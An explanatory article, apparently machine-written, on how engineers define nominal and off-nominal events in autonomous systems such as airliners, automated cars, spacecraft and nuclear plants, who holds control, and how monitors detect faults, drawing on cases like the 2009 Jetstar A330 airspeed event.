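# Nominal and Off-Nominal Events in Autonomous Systems, and Who Holds Control

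## What nominal, off-nominal, control and responsibility mean

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out a task for some time without a person directing each step. Examples include aircraft autopilots, spacecraft, self-driving cars, drones, software agents and the automatic controllers in nuclear plants. Engineers divide the events that can happen to such a system into nominal and off-nominal. A nominal event falls within the conditions and behaviour that the design specifies as normal, while an off-nominal event falls outside them and may be anything from a small deviation to a complete failure. Designers use this division when they decide whether the machine or a person should act, and it also comes up when people have to decide who is responsible for something that went wrong.

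A 2009 flight illustrates the division. On 28 October, a Jetstar Airbus A330 was flying from Narita, Japan, to Coolangatta, Australia, at 39,000 feet, with 203 passengers aboard and the autopilot engaged. An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each feeding its own computer. Soon after the aircraft entered cloud, something, probably ice crystals, blocked two of them for a few seconds.

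The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Unreliable airspeed indication 710 km south of Guam* (2011), gives the sequence almost second by second. At 15:37:17 the captain's airspeed reading began to fall from about 250 knots to about 50. Two seconds later the autopilot and the autothrust, which sets engine power, disconnected. Two seconds after that the flight controls switched to a reduced mode without some of the protections that keep the aircraft inside safe limits. By 15:37:22 the captain's reading was back to normal. The crew checked the aircraft's attitude and thrust, compared the three airspeed indicators, found that they agreed, and re-engaged the autopilot at 15:37:35. Forty seconds later it disconnected again and they switched to the aircraft's other autopilot, and the flight path did not change at any point.

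Airbus's design had settled who should fly during those sixteen seconds without an autopilot. The guidance computers constantly compare the three airspeed sources. If one strays too far from the other two, the computers reject it and the autopilot stays on. If the remaining two then disagree, the autopilot disconnects, because two sources can't form a majority. The same logic caused the second disconnection. The computer behind the autopilot in use had already rejected one source for the rest of the flight, so a brief disagreement between the other two was enough to disconnect it. The computer behind the spare autopilot had not locked out any source, and the crew had no further trouble with it.

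### Nominal and off-nominal

In engineering, "nominal" means roughly "according to plan". *Off Nominal Testing*, a page of guidance in NASA's Software Engineering Handbook, describes off-nominal behaviours as unexpected or unintended. They arise when something disrupts the system, such as events in an unpredicted order, an out-of-range data value, or a problem with hardware, memory or the network. The guidance classifies all behaviour by whether the system functions correctly and whether an engineer can trace the behaviour to a written requirement or design document.

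| | In the requirements | Not in the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **Functioning** | Good behaviour: an autopilot holds the altitude that the crew selected | Good surprise: a developers' back door works as its makers hoped |
| **Not functioning** | Bug or defect: a queue delivers the same message twice | Bad surprise: a program crashes because nobody specified an error handler |

Only the top-left cell is nominal. Testers found the duplicate message in messaging software from NASA's Goddard centre, where one published message could arrive twice if two requests for it came close together. It counts as a bug on the fair assumption that the requirements called for a message to leave the queue once somebody had read it. The missing error handler can be worse than a bug, since no document would lead an engineer to look for it.

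The top-right cell covers cases such as a back door that gives developers and testers easy access to the system. NASA counts it as off-nominal because no requirement mentions it, even though it works and breaks nothing. This matters because an attacker may find the back door, and a later developer who doesn't know about it may change or remove it without noticing.

Under this definition, "nominal" means that a system matches its documentation, so the label is only as good as the documentation. In *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, Leveson and Katz (2004) objected to how some organisations sorted odd behaviour in space hardware into "in family" and "out of family". Under the definitions then in use, anyone could relabel an anomaly as in-family once the organisation had accepted or waived it, even if it violated the requirements.

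NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft marked as not yet approved, instead defines the terms by intention and expectation. Nominal means "an intended, acceptable state or behavior", while an off-nominal state falls outside the expected ones and may be anomalous, degraded or failed. The developers' back door might well be nominal under that definition, since somebody intended it and found it acceptable. Two NASA documents can therefore classify the same software differently, and a claim that a system "operated nominally" means little without knowing the speaker's definition.

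Researchers who study how people work with machines use the term more loosely. In *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, Foyle and Hooey (2003) call a scenario nominal when operations follow standard procedures and off-nominal when the unexpected occurs, from minor deviations that happen often in service to the catastrophic failure of a system. They had used simulators to test cockpit displays for taxiing aircraft. The unexpected events included stop lights on a taxiway, a controller's clearance to the wrong concourse, and an aircraft that crossed in front of the pilot but was missing from the electronic map. In the harshest trial, the captain's head-up display showed a route that differed from the one on the map in front of both pilots.

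Foyle and Hooey rated the wrong clearance as barely disruptive because controllers often amend clearances in real operations. An event can therefore be common and still count as off-nominal. Foyle and Hooey saved the display conflict for the last trial because they expected it to damage the crew's trust in the system and in each other, and one first officer did sharply tell the captain to communicate more.

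### Fault, failure, anomaly, contingency, emergency

Several narrower terms overlap with "off-nominal", and engineers define some of them differently. In NASA's fault-management draft, an anomaly is the unexpected performance of an intended function, and a failure is its unacceptable performance. For example, an airspeed sensor that reads a few knots high for no known reason shows an anomaly, while one that reads 50 knots at cruising speed has failed. A fault is the physical or logical cause that explains a failure, and the draft's introduction limits the word to causes inside the system. In control engineering, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as the unpermitted deviation itself and a failure as a permanent interruption of something the system was able to do.

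The Jetstar flight is a different kind of event under each vocabulary. Later tests of the blocked probes found no defect that would explain the bad readings, and the likely cause was ice from outside. Under NASA's narrower definition, that is a failure without a fault. Under IFAC's, it is a fault, because the reading left its permitted range, but not a failure, because the reading returned within five seconds. In September 2015, an Airbus A320 lost its autopilot and autothrust while climbing out of Perth, and the ATSB found blocked drain holes in the pitot probes, which kept water from draining. That case would count as a fault under both vocabularies.

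"Contingency" and "emergency" describe the response more than the cause. In ordinary engineering use, a contingency is an event that somebody has planned for. NASA's draft lists contingency procedures among the documents that a project produces but does not define the word. An emergency threatens harm soon enough to require immediate action. Airlines divide their procedures into normal, abnormal and emergency, and the Jetstar crew's airspeed checklist was an abnormal procedure. The ATSB describes abnormal events as unpredicted events that affect the crew's use of normal procedures. The Jetstar event was unpredicted only in the sense that nobody foresaw this flight losing its airspeed readings at 15:37. Airbus had predicted that some flight would, and had written the checklist.

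### Familiar, anticipated and unanticipated events

An event can thus surprise the crew without surprising the designer. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), a paper on displays for the operators of complex plants, classifies events by that difference. Familiar events come up often, and operators handle them with skills gained through training and experience. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience to draw on, but designers have foreseen them and supplied a procedure, a decision aid or an automatic controller. Unanticipated events are also rare, and designers have supplied nothing for them, so operators have to improvise. The paper presents these categories as areas on a continuum.

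Neither Jetstar pilot could recall meeting unreliable airspeed in flight before, although Airbus had anticipated it and had included an exercise on it in its recommended training since 2003. Most of the airline's A330 pilots had come from its A320 fleet, and the contractor that trained the A320 pilots had left the exercise out. The captain could not recall ever practising it in a simulator. The crew followed the written procedure and had little to do, because the three airspeed readings agreed again by the time they looked. If the disagreement had lasted and they had been unable to find the faulty source, the procedure would have required them to choose pitch and thrust from printed tables and land without any speed reference. Designers may therefore anticipate an event and recommend training for it without that training reaching the pilots.

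Designers may also anticipate an event only in part. In July 2018 another A330 took off from Brisbane with covers still on all three pitot probes (ATSB, *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off*, 2025). Early in the take-off, red flags replaced the airspeed on the pilots' main displays, and the crew had no valid airspeed for the whole flight. Airbus had long had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the A330 gave no audible alert when two or more airspeed sources failed during take-off, although other critical failures set off both a sound and a visual warning (ATSB, 2022). Airbus has since developed an audible alert for this failure.

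Vicente and Rasmussen hold that unanticipated events are the major cause of life-threatening accidents. They reason that nobody can design a plant against every possible event, so designers choose a set of representative scenarios that seem likely and severe enough to be worth the effort. The task force on the lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had already pointed out that such a set is never exhaustive. When something outside the set happens, no procedure fits, and the displays may not help either, because designers commonly decide what to show by listing events and asking what an operator would need for each.

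People also make different kinds of errors in unanticipated events than in routine work. In routine work they mostly commit slips, where the intention is right but the execution goes wrong, and clear labels and a sensible layout reduce these. In an unanticipated event the danger is a mistake, where someone competently carries out a wrong intention, and better labels don't prevent that.

Vicente and Rasmussen cite reviews of 29 nuclear cases with major consequences and 100 air transport accidents, done at the Risø laboratory in Denmark. The reviews found that the errors that caused accidents arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen or could not have foreseen. The reviews are decades old and covered only events that ended badly. They left out events that a checklist or an automatic controller dealt with, so the sample leans towards unanticipated events.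 The reviews are decent evidence that unanticipated events account for much of the harm that remains once designers have done their work, but they don't show how often people cope with such events successfully.

### Control authority and responsibility

Control authority is the power to determine what a system does at a given moment. Responsibility is the duty to act, or to answer for the outcome. One person often has both, so the two are easy to confuse.

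The aircraft in the Jetstar event had lost its airspeed readings once before, on 15 March 2009, while the captain was on a rest break and the second officer was in the left-hand seat. Aviation rules generally hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight whether or not that pilot is at the controls, so the captain was responsible for the aircraft but had no control over it. The autopilot controlled it until it disconnected, and then the crew in the cockpit did. Responsibility and control were less separated on the October flight. The first officer was the handling pilot, with the duty of flying, while the autopilot moved the controls, but he kept some authority because he could take over whenever he chose.

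A person can also have authority without responsibility. A developer who enters a running system through an undocumented back door can determine what it does but has no assigned duty to operate it.

New equipment can shift authority. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, gives the example of TCAS, a device that warns pilots of converging aircraft and orders them to climb or descend. Air traffic controllers used to give those orders. With TCAS, Boy writes, authority moved from the ground to the aircraft and from humans to machines. If people are unsure who holds authority, the result can be fatal. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend when their TCAS ordered them to climb. They followed the controller and collided with an aircraft that was descending on its own TCAS order.

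### A rule of thumb to test

A common rule of thumb connects these distinctions by assigning nominal events to the machine and the rest to the human. Boy comes close to stating this rule. In his account, procedures and automation work well inside a "validity space" of known or expected conditions, similar to what carmakers call an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated car should work. Outside that space, he argues, the rigidity of procedures and automation soon leads to instability, and people have to solve the problem. There is a good argument for the rule, because conventional automation contains only the responses that somebody thought to put in it.

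The rule does not describe existing systems well, though. The A330's computers can reject a bad airspeed source and keep flying, handling an off-nominal event on their own. NASA requires safety-critical software to respond to an off-nominal condition in time to prevent a hazardous event. A spacecraft may put itself into safe mode, a reduced and predictable state, or the ground or the crew may command it, depending on the mission. According to NASA's draft, the onboard system usually has to keep operating through a failure during an orbit insertion or a docking. TCAS gives its orders when two aircraft are on course to collide. Designers foresaw the event in all these cases, and in most of them a person would be too slow or too far away to respond.

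The rule looks strongest for unanticipated events, where no one has prepared a response for the machine to carry out. But it then depends on the person who receives control noticing in time, understanding what has happened and being able to fly, drive or steer from there. The Jetstar crew had smooth air, a checklist and three indicators that agreed again within seconds. Five months earlier another A330, Air France flight 447, had transmitted many of the same fault messages before it crashed into the Atlantic. Boy himself argues that a fixed division of functions between people and machines is not enough and that the division has to change with the situation. This is harder to design than any of the graded schemes, known as levels of automation, that engineers use to describe who does what.

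## How designers draw the boundary of normal operation

Any rule that assigns nominal events to the machine depends on a written definition of what is nominal for that machine. Car makers list the conditions in which an automated system should work. Aircraft makers set limits on speed, altitude and load, and then decide how rarely each kind of failure may happen. Nuclear engineers sort situations into classes, from ordinary operation to core meltdown.

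### Cars: a list of conditions

The boundary for an automated car is its operational design domain (ODD), which is written by the company developing the system. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for the US road safety regulator, sorts an ODD's contents into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed and traffic, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones. It also fills in a sample ODD for a "traffic jam drive", a feature that drives the car in slow highway traffic while a person stays ready to take over. The report drew largely on press releases, technical papers and other public material because many such features were still concepts or prototypes.

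| Condition | Sample entry for the traffic jam feature |
|---|---|
| Road | Divided highway with several lanes; no ramps |
| Speed | From 0 to just under 37 mph (about 60 km/h) |
| Traffic | Heavy only, with a vehicle ahead to follow and a convoy in the next lane |
| Lane markings | Clear; no temporary markings or cones |
| Road users | Cars and trucks; no pedestrians or cyclists |
| Obstacles | No animals or debris |
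| Weather | No information, but possibly mild rain and typical temperatures |
| Light | No information |

The sample sets strict limits on roads but includes almost nothing about weather and light, so a reader can't tell whether it covers a dry highway at midnight. That gap partly reflects what companies had chosen to publish. Thorn and colleagues also describe a harder problem. Conditions such as rain vary continuously, so a developer who permits light rain still has to decide where moderate rain begins, and the car has to be able to detect when the rain reaches that point.

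Even a yes-or-no entry in an ODD can be ambiguous. The sample allows a speed of zero, as a traffic jam feature must, but puts "stopped vehicles" outside the ODD. Presumably this means vehicles that were already stationary when the car came upon them, because the car ahead in a jam stops repeatedly. An engineer who took the entry literally would build a feature that treats every stopped car ahead as outside the ODD.

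An ODD can also shrink during a trip. Thorn and colleagues describe continuing to drive under a reduced ODD, such as daylight only or low speeds only, as one option when a component fails. A night drive that began as nominal may then become off-nominal even though the road has not changed.

### Aircraft: an envelope and a probability

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. If it flies too slowly, the wings stall and lose lift. If it flies too fast, air loads and shock waves threaten its structure or its controls. US rules require a large airliner's structure to withstand a lift force of at least two and a half times the aircraft's weight, with a further 50 per cent margin before it breaks. The limits change with weight and altitude, and at cruising height the range between too slow and too fast can become narrow. Pilots and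 computers rely largely on the airspeed reading to determine where the aircraft is in that range, so the Jetstar crew briefly could not reliably tell how close they were to the boundary, although the aircraft never came near it.

The envelope describes how an aircraft with working systems should fly. For failures, designers of large aircraft follow the US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1, which sets the permitted probability of a failure condition according to the severity of its effects. The FAA first issued the circular in 1982 and released the current revision in August 2024.

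| Severity of the failure condition | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| No safety effect | No limit |
| Minor | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Below about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Below about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic (several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft) | Below 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure came from a rough calculation. Regulators estimated that serious accidents had occurred about once in a million flight hours and that about a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems. That gave one accident in ten million hours from all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred.

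The FAA describes a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour as one that nobody expects to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would accumulate 90 million hours. A single failure condition at exactly one in a billion per hour would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time, which fits the description. A hundred such conditions would cause nine accidents on average. Most conditions should be much less likely than one in a billion, so nine is an upper figure, but the description applies only to each condition separately.

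A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. Designers must assume that any system can fail on any flight and that another failure may follow. The 2024 revision also requires them to eliminate, as far as is practical, failures that stay hidden until a second failure exposes them, and to manage the risk from those that remain.

These rules treat failure as an anticipated off-nominal event that the design has to handle. They work less well for mistakes in the design itself. By the late 1970s, people certifying aircraft with digital systems had realised that statistical methods couldn't predict the effects of software errors. The circular therefore gives no failure rate for such errors and calls for a more rigorous development process when their consequences would be worse.

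### Nuclear plants: a ladder of states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its safety requirements for reactor design, divides the conditions that designers must consider into "plant states". The requirements define these states in words, so the frequencies below are indicative figures from guidance and common practice. National regulators set the boundaries somewhat differently.

| Plant state | Example | Rough frequency per reactor per year |
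|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Running at power, start-up, refuelling | Routine |
| Anticipated operational occurrence | The turbine trips, or the plant loses its grid connection | More than 1 in 100 |
| Design basis accident | A large coolant pipe breaks | About 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million |
| Design extension condition without core melting | The grid and the emergency diesel generators fail together | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million |
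| Design extension condition with core melting | Cooling fails for long enough to melt the fuel | Below about 1 in 1 million |

An anticipated operational occurrence is a departure from normal operation that designers expect at least once in a plant's life and provide for so that it does no significant damage. The IAEA classes it with normal operation as "operational states" and puts the other states under "accident conditions". A plant therefore has one boundary where normal operation ends and another where accident conditions begin, and anticipated operational occurrences fall between them. Cockpit abnormal procedures cover much the same range of events, though aviation has no such formal name for it.

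Design extension conditions are accidents more severe than design basis accidents, the ones for which designers size the main safety systems. The IAEA adopted the term in its 2012 requirements so that designers would prepare for events they had previously treated as beyond the design. Designers may use realistic assumptions to analyse design extension conditions but must use pessimistic ones for design basis accidents. The two classes overlap in frequency because a rare single fault and an equally rare combination of faults can be classed differently.

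### The UN rules for automated cars

An ODD only separates permitted conditions from forbidden ones, while the nuclear scheme also grades possible events. The newest international rules for cars add a form of grading. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The forum held two votes on identical rules, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. In one, more than half of the 62 countries in a 1958 agreement took part and unanimously backed what is now UN Regulation No. 185. In the other, 13 countries, including the US, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

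The rules sort driving into nominal, critical and failure situations. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must perform the whole driving task within its ODD, obey traffic rules, avoid collisions, and limit the risks from its own limitations and failures. Roughly, the system must obey traffic rules and drive competently in a nominal situation, avoid the collision in a critical one, and limit the harm from a fault in a failure. For failures, a June amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, covers how the manufacturer describes the feature's response, which may be a fallback, redundant or dissimilar systems, or the removal of automated functions.

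A critical situation can arise without a fault or a departure from the ODD. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a road within the ODD, the car may be working properly and every listed condition may be met. Such an event is off-nominal for the driving task even though the system is healthy. A sensor can also fail on an empty road when no collision is imminent. Leaving the ODD is another kind of event, and regulators are still working out the details. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a British paper for a working-group session in October 2026 lists open questions about what should happen to an automated feature after the car has left its ODD.

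The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a binding EU law on automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, sets separate duties for nominal scenarios, critical scenarios and the ODD boundary. Duties in nominal scenarios include choosing a suitable path around tight curves and ramps, keeping a safe distance and adjusting speed in advance. In critical scenarios, the car must avoid every collision with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path in the direction of driving. Under the ODD boundary duties, the car goes straight to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, if it detects misuse or damage. If a brief positioning error makes it wrongly appear to have left the ODD, it may carry on once it has confirmed its position.

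Some of these duties depend on a boundary that the manufacturer draws. The regulation bases the safe distance on the "smallest relevant object", which it defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies that object, and testers then place it in demanding positions at the top and bottom of ramps, behind curves and in parking spaces. However, a manufacturer with a weaker detector could declare a larger object, and the listed tests would then include nothing smaller, such as a crawling child. The approval authority can require extra scenarios and sets the pass and fail criteria, so it can close this gap if it notices it.

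The UN rules also leave much to the manufacturer. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes rules that rely more on a company's safety management, documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is sensible for a machine that will meet more situations than any test track can reproduce, but it means that a regulator mostly examines the company's own account of where normal operation ends.

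### Finding off-nominal events before they happen

After setting the boundary, designers have to work out what might lie outside it. Leveson, the MIT engineer who objected to the "in family" label, argued in a 2004 study of software in spacecraft accidents that specifications tend to describe nominal behaviour well but off-nominal behaviour very incompletely, and that they rarely state what the software must not do. NASA makes a similar complaint in its software handbook, that engineers often treat off-nominal behaviour as an afterthought.

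The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, one of the accidents Leveson studied, shows how this happens. The lander's software was meant to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors could give a brief false signal as the legs unfolded high above the surface, but the software requirements did not describe it. The review board concluded that the software most probably stored the false signal and shut down the engines about 40 metres up, causing the lander to fall. Nobody could confirm this because the lander sent no data during its descent.

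Several methods look for such omissions, and they start from different places.

Hazard analysis identifies possible harms and their causes. In one common form, failure mode and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and trace the effects through the rest of the system. Thorn and colleagues did this for a generic automated car and found that most failures were cases of missing, poor or late information. For instance, an intermittent power fault in a camera could make the car's estimate of its position in the lane unstable and cause it to drift out. This method finds failures well, but it would probably have missed the lander's problem, because the sensors behaved as their makers knew they would and the software met its requirements.

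Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, was made for accidents of that type. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that send commands and receive feedback. For each command they ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe, and finally they look for circumstances that could bring each one about. For a valet-parking car's brake command, the four questions might produce these answers:

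- The car doesn't brake when a child is in its path.
- It brakes when it shouldn't, and a car close behind hits it.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brake too soon on a ramp and rolls.

A broken part could cause any of these, but so could a correct reading that arrives late, or two working controllers that each assume the other is holding the car. In a 2014 paper, Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and found causes that an earlier fault-tree analysis had not included. A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The people who made the comparison had developed or adopted STPA, and the additional causes are not all equally likely or useful. The result is still good evidence that an analysis restricted to failures misses some causes.

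Road-vehicle standards now recognise the same gap. ISO (2022) distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, which ISO 26262 covers, from hazards caused by insufficient specification or performance, which ISO 21448 covers. ISO 21448 would apply to a camera that has no fault but cannot pick out a white trailer against a bright sky.

An ordinary use case describes a user reaching a goal, while a misuse case describes a harmful use and how the system should respond. Engineers use misuse cases mostly for security, but NASA notes that the source of harm can also be a failing safety device, such as a car's brakes, or dangerous weather. For the traffic jam feature, an analyst might write a case in which low sun washes out the lane markings and then have to specify what the car should do. The method is cheap and easy to explain to people who aren't engineers, but it covers only the problems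 its users can imagine.

NASA also describes a way to find unintended commands without relying on imagination. Engineers who test software often model it as a set of states and the commands that move it from one state to another. The model normally contains only the moves that the designers intended. A tool can compare the commands in each state with the list of all possible commands and add any that are missing.

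A delivery robot might have three working states (Ready, Driving and Paused) and four commands (start, pause, resume and stop). The procedure skips the model's start and exit points and pairs each working state with each command, which gives 12 pairs. The nominal model specifies five of them.

| State | start | pause | resume | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ready** | go to Driving | *test* | *test* | *test* |
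| **Driving** | *test* | go to Paused | *test* | go to Ready |
| **Paused** | *test* | *test* | go to Driving | go to Ready |

The tool generates a test for each of the other seven and runs it on the real software. If the command is impossible in that state, for example because the screen has no such button, the tool removes the pair. Otherwise, the test passes if the robot ignores the command and stays in the same state. Suppose the robot has paused because someone is standing in front of it, and a dispatcher presses "start" for a new job. If the robot loads the job and drives off, the test fails, and the engineers have found an off-nominal behaviour that no requirement mentioned.

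The procedure covers every pair, and a computer can write the tests. Its weak point is the assumption that ignoring an unspecified command is correct. If a dispatcher presses "pause" an instant before the robot leaves Ready, ignoring the command may be the worst choice, because the dispatcher evidently wanted the robot to stay put. The tool can list the seven cases, but a person still has to decide whether ignoring the command is right in each one.

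The procedure also leaves out timing, data values and long histories. Four commands can form 1,024 five-command sequences. NASA says that models with off-nominal moves quickly become large, and that their tests mix normal and abnormal steps, which makes a failure hard to interpret. The handbook recommends starting with short tests of a single requirement and building up. Engineers at the Fraunhofer research centre narrowed the search with patterns of likely faults, such as doing something, undoing it and trying to undo it again. The second attempt to undo exposed the message that arrived twice in Goddard's software.

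Engineers can also try to make the running system fail without using a model of it. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the software random and often invalid data. In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt a variable or cut off a resource such as memory or the network. NASA recommends using such tests alongside requirements analysis.

### Where the boundary fails

Even a careful boundary can fail when each condition is within its limits but the combination is unsafe. An ODD checklist can miss this because it checks each condition separately. Suppose the traffic jam feature runs at 37 mph, or about 16.5 metres per second, and takes half a second to react. It needs about 28 metres to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 7 metres per second squared, and about 42 metres on a wet road, where it can brake at 4. Suppose also that its cameras detect an obstacle at 60 metres in good light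 and at 30 metres with a low sun ahead. The car can stop in time on a dry road in low sun or on a wet road in good light, but not on a wet road in low sun. A checklist with separate rows for rain and sun would still allow it to operate there. The figures are invented, but the effect is common wherever two conditions reduce the same safety margin.

Faults combine in the same way. Thorn and colleagues warn that small simultaneous errors in separate parts of an automated car could produce unintended behaviour. They suggest using simulation to cover many combinations. They say a "reasonable worst case" may be enough for general safety assessments, but testers need to go beyond reasonable cases to find the system's limits.

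Aviation's probability rule also handles combinations of failures poorly, because designers often reach very small figures by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If one failure in a hundred comes from a shared cause that disables both channels, the figure rises to about once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit for a catastrophe. The three airspeed probes on an A330 are separate instruments, but ice in a single cloud can block all of them, and so can covers left on by a ground crew.

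Designers may also include the right event but get its size wrong. By the March 2011 earthquake, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a tsunami design height of about 6 metres. The waves that reached the plant were more than twice as high, and they flooded the emergency generators and led to three core meltdowns. A check for missing hazards would not have caught the problem, because the plant's boundary already included tsunamis.

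A boundary can also become wrong when engineers reuse it on a new machine. Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996 because its guidance units ran software from the older Ariane 4. One line converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that could hold only numbers up to 32,767. After analysis, the engineers had left this conversion unprotected because the value could not grow that large on an Ariane 4 flight. The Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the value overflowed on a flight that was nominal for the rocket but off-nominal for the software. The main and backup units shut down in quick succession because both ran the same code.

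People's sense of what is normal may also shift while the boundary on paper stays fixed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the space shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and because those flights returned safely, they came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Relabelling anomalies as "in family", which Leveson and Katz criticised, is a formal version of the same habit.

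On 16 July 2013, the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano nearly died during a spacewalk outside the International Space Station. Less than an hour after he went out, water began to collect in his helmet. It spread over his eyes and nose, and he made his way back to the airlock partly by feel. Contamination had blocked small holes in a part of the suit that separates water from the air supply, and water had spilled into the ventilation loop.

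The same suit had leaked a week earlier. The crew found water in the helmet after a spacewalk on 9 July, and the ground team concluded that a drink bag had leaked. NASA's mishap board found that people in the programme had come to see small amounts of water in helmets as normal and generally believed that drink bags leak. Flight controllers were also reluctant to start the formal anomaly process, which they saw as demanding, and the programme pressed everyone to save crew time. Nobody had rewritten a requirement to permit water in a helmet, so the first leak was still off-nominal by any written definition. But because a leaking drink bag was a familiar explanation, nobody investigated properly before the suit was used again.

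Boards that investigate accidents know the outcome, which makes an early warning look clearer than it was at the time. Crews and controllers deal with many small oddities that are harmless, and no board studies those. The spacewalk is still unusually strong evidence, because the two leaks involved the same suit and came a week apart.

Boeing's Starliner capsule is a less clear-cut example. In June 2024, on its first flight with a crew, five of its small manoeuvring thrusters shut down as it approached the space station. Four recovered and the capsule docked, but NASA eventually sent it home without its two astronauts, who returned the following year on another spacecraft. Ground tests that summer pointed to heat as the cause, since it could make a small seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Thrusters had also shut down on the capsule's uncrewed test flight in 2022.

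NASA's investigation, released in February 2026, criticised gaps in hardware testing and earlier inquiries that had stopped before finding the cause of the thruster problems. NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Unlike the water in the helmet, the shutdowns never passed as normal. Engineers logged and studied them, but the programme had come to accept flying again before anyone could fully explain them.

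## How a system detects that it has left normal operation

A written boundary has no effect until some part of the running system, called the monitor, compares the current situation with it. The monitor takes in measurements, tests them, usually waits to see whether the result lasts, and then produces an output, such as a warning light, a message to the ground or a command that changes what the machine does. People can do this job, as the Jetstar crew did when they compared their three airspeed indicators, but most monitors in autonomous systems are software.

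### The parts of a monitor

*Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, describes a complete monitor for the Space Launch System, NASA's large rocket for crewed flights. An abort trigger detects a condition that threatens the crew and recommends that they escape. NASA does not publish the real design data, so the example is a simplified trigger that detects low pressure in a propellant tank, which can lead to an explosion.

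Four sensors measure the pressure, two sets of electronics turn the signals into numbers, and three flight computers each receive all four readings. A computer can first discard readings that look corrupt. It then averages the rest and compares the average with a fixed threshold. If the average stays beyond the threshold for a set time, called the persistence period, the computer recommends an abort.

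Suppose, for illustration, that four sensors measure a healthy pressure of 40 units and the computer recommends an abort when their average falls below 32. If one sensor fails to zero, the average drops to 30 and the computer recommends aborting a healthy flight, which is a false positive. If the pressure really falls to 28 while one sensor is stuck at 60, the top of its scale, the average is 36 and the computer does nothing, which is a false negative. Taking a middle value or discarding the bad reading before averaging would give the right answer in both cases. Sudden jumps to zero or full scale are fairly easy to catch, but slow drift is much harder because each reading looks plausible.

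The persistence period filters out brief disturbances. Schulte's doctoral thesis, *A State Machine Architecture for Aerospace Vehicle Fault Protection* (2018), gives the example of a vehicle whose position must stay between 1 and 2.5 metres. The monitor reports a fault only if the position stays outside those limits for more than a minute. A single stray reading at 0.75 minutes has no effect, while a lasting violation that begins at about 1.75 minutes produces a fault report at about 2.75. This rule delays the report by a minute, which is too long for some faults. The A330's autopilot disconnected two seconds after the captain's airspeed reading began to fall, and a monitor that waited a minute would have missed the whole event.

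### Limit checks

The simplest test compares a measurement with a fixed upper or lower bound. Spacecraft use such limit checks for voltages, currents, temperatures and rotation rates. If the limits are too wide, a fault may damage the hardware before the monitor responds (Hogan, 2009, *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*). If they are too narrow, the spacecraft switches to backup equipment or interrupts its mission unnecessarily.

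Engineers can set the limits by listing how each component fails and choosing limits that detect those failures, or by starting from the outcomes they most want to prevent, such as a spacecraft tumbling, and choosing limits that leave time to stop them. Because components wear, Hogan recommends that ground controllers be able to adjust limits and persistence counts during a mission.

A limit check does not account for context. A motor current that is normal in a climb may indicate trouble when the aircraft is level, but a fixed limit has to allow both. A limit check also does not detect a sensor that is stuck at a plausible value or that reads too high by a constant amount.

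### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

A model-based check deals with context by calculating what the measurement should be. If *y* is the measured value and *ŷ* is the value that a model predicts from the commands sent, the difference between them is the residual:

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

The monitor raises an alarm when the size of *r* exceeds a threshold, usually for a set time or number of occurrences.

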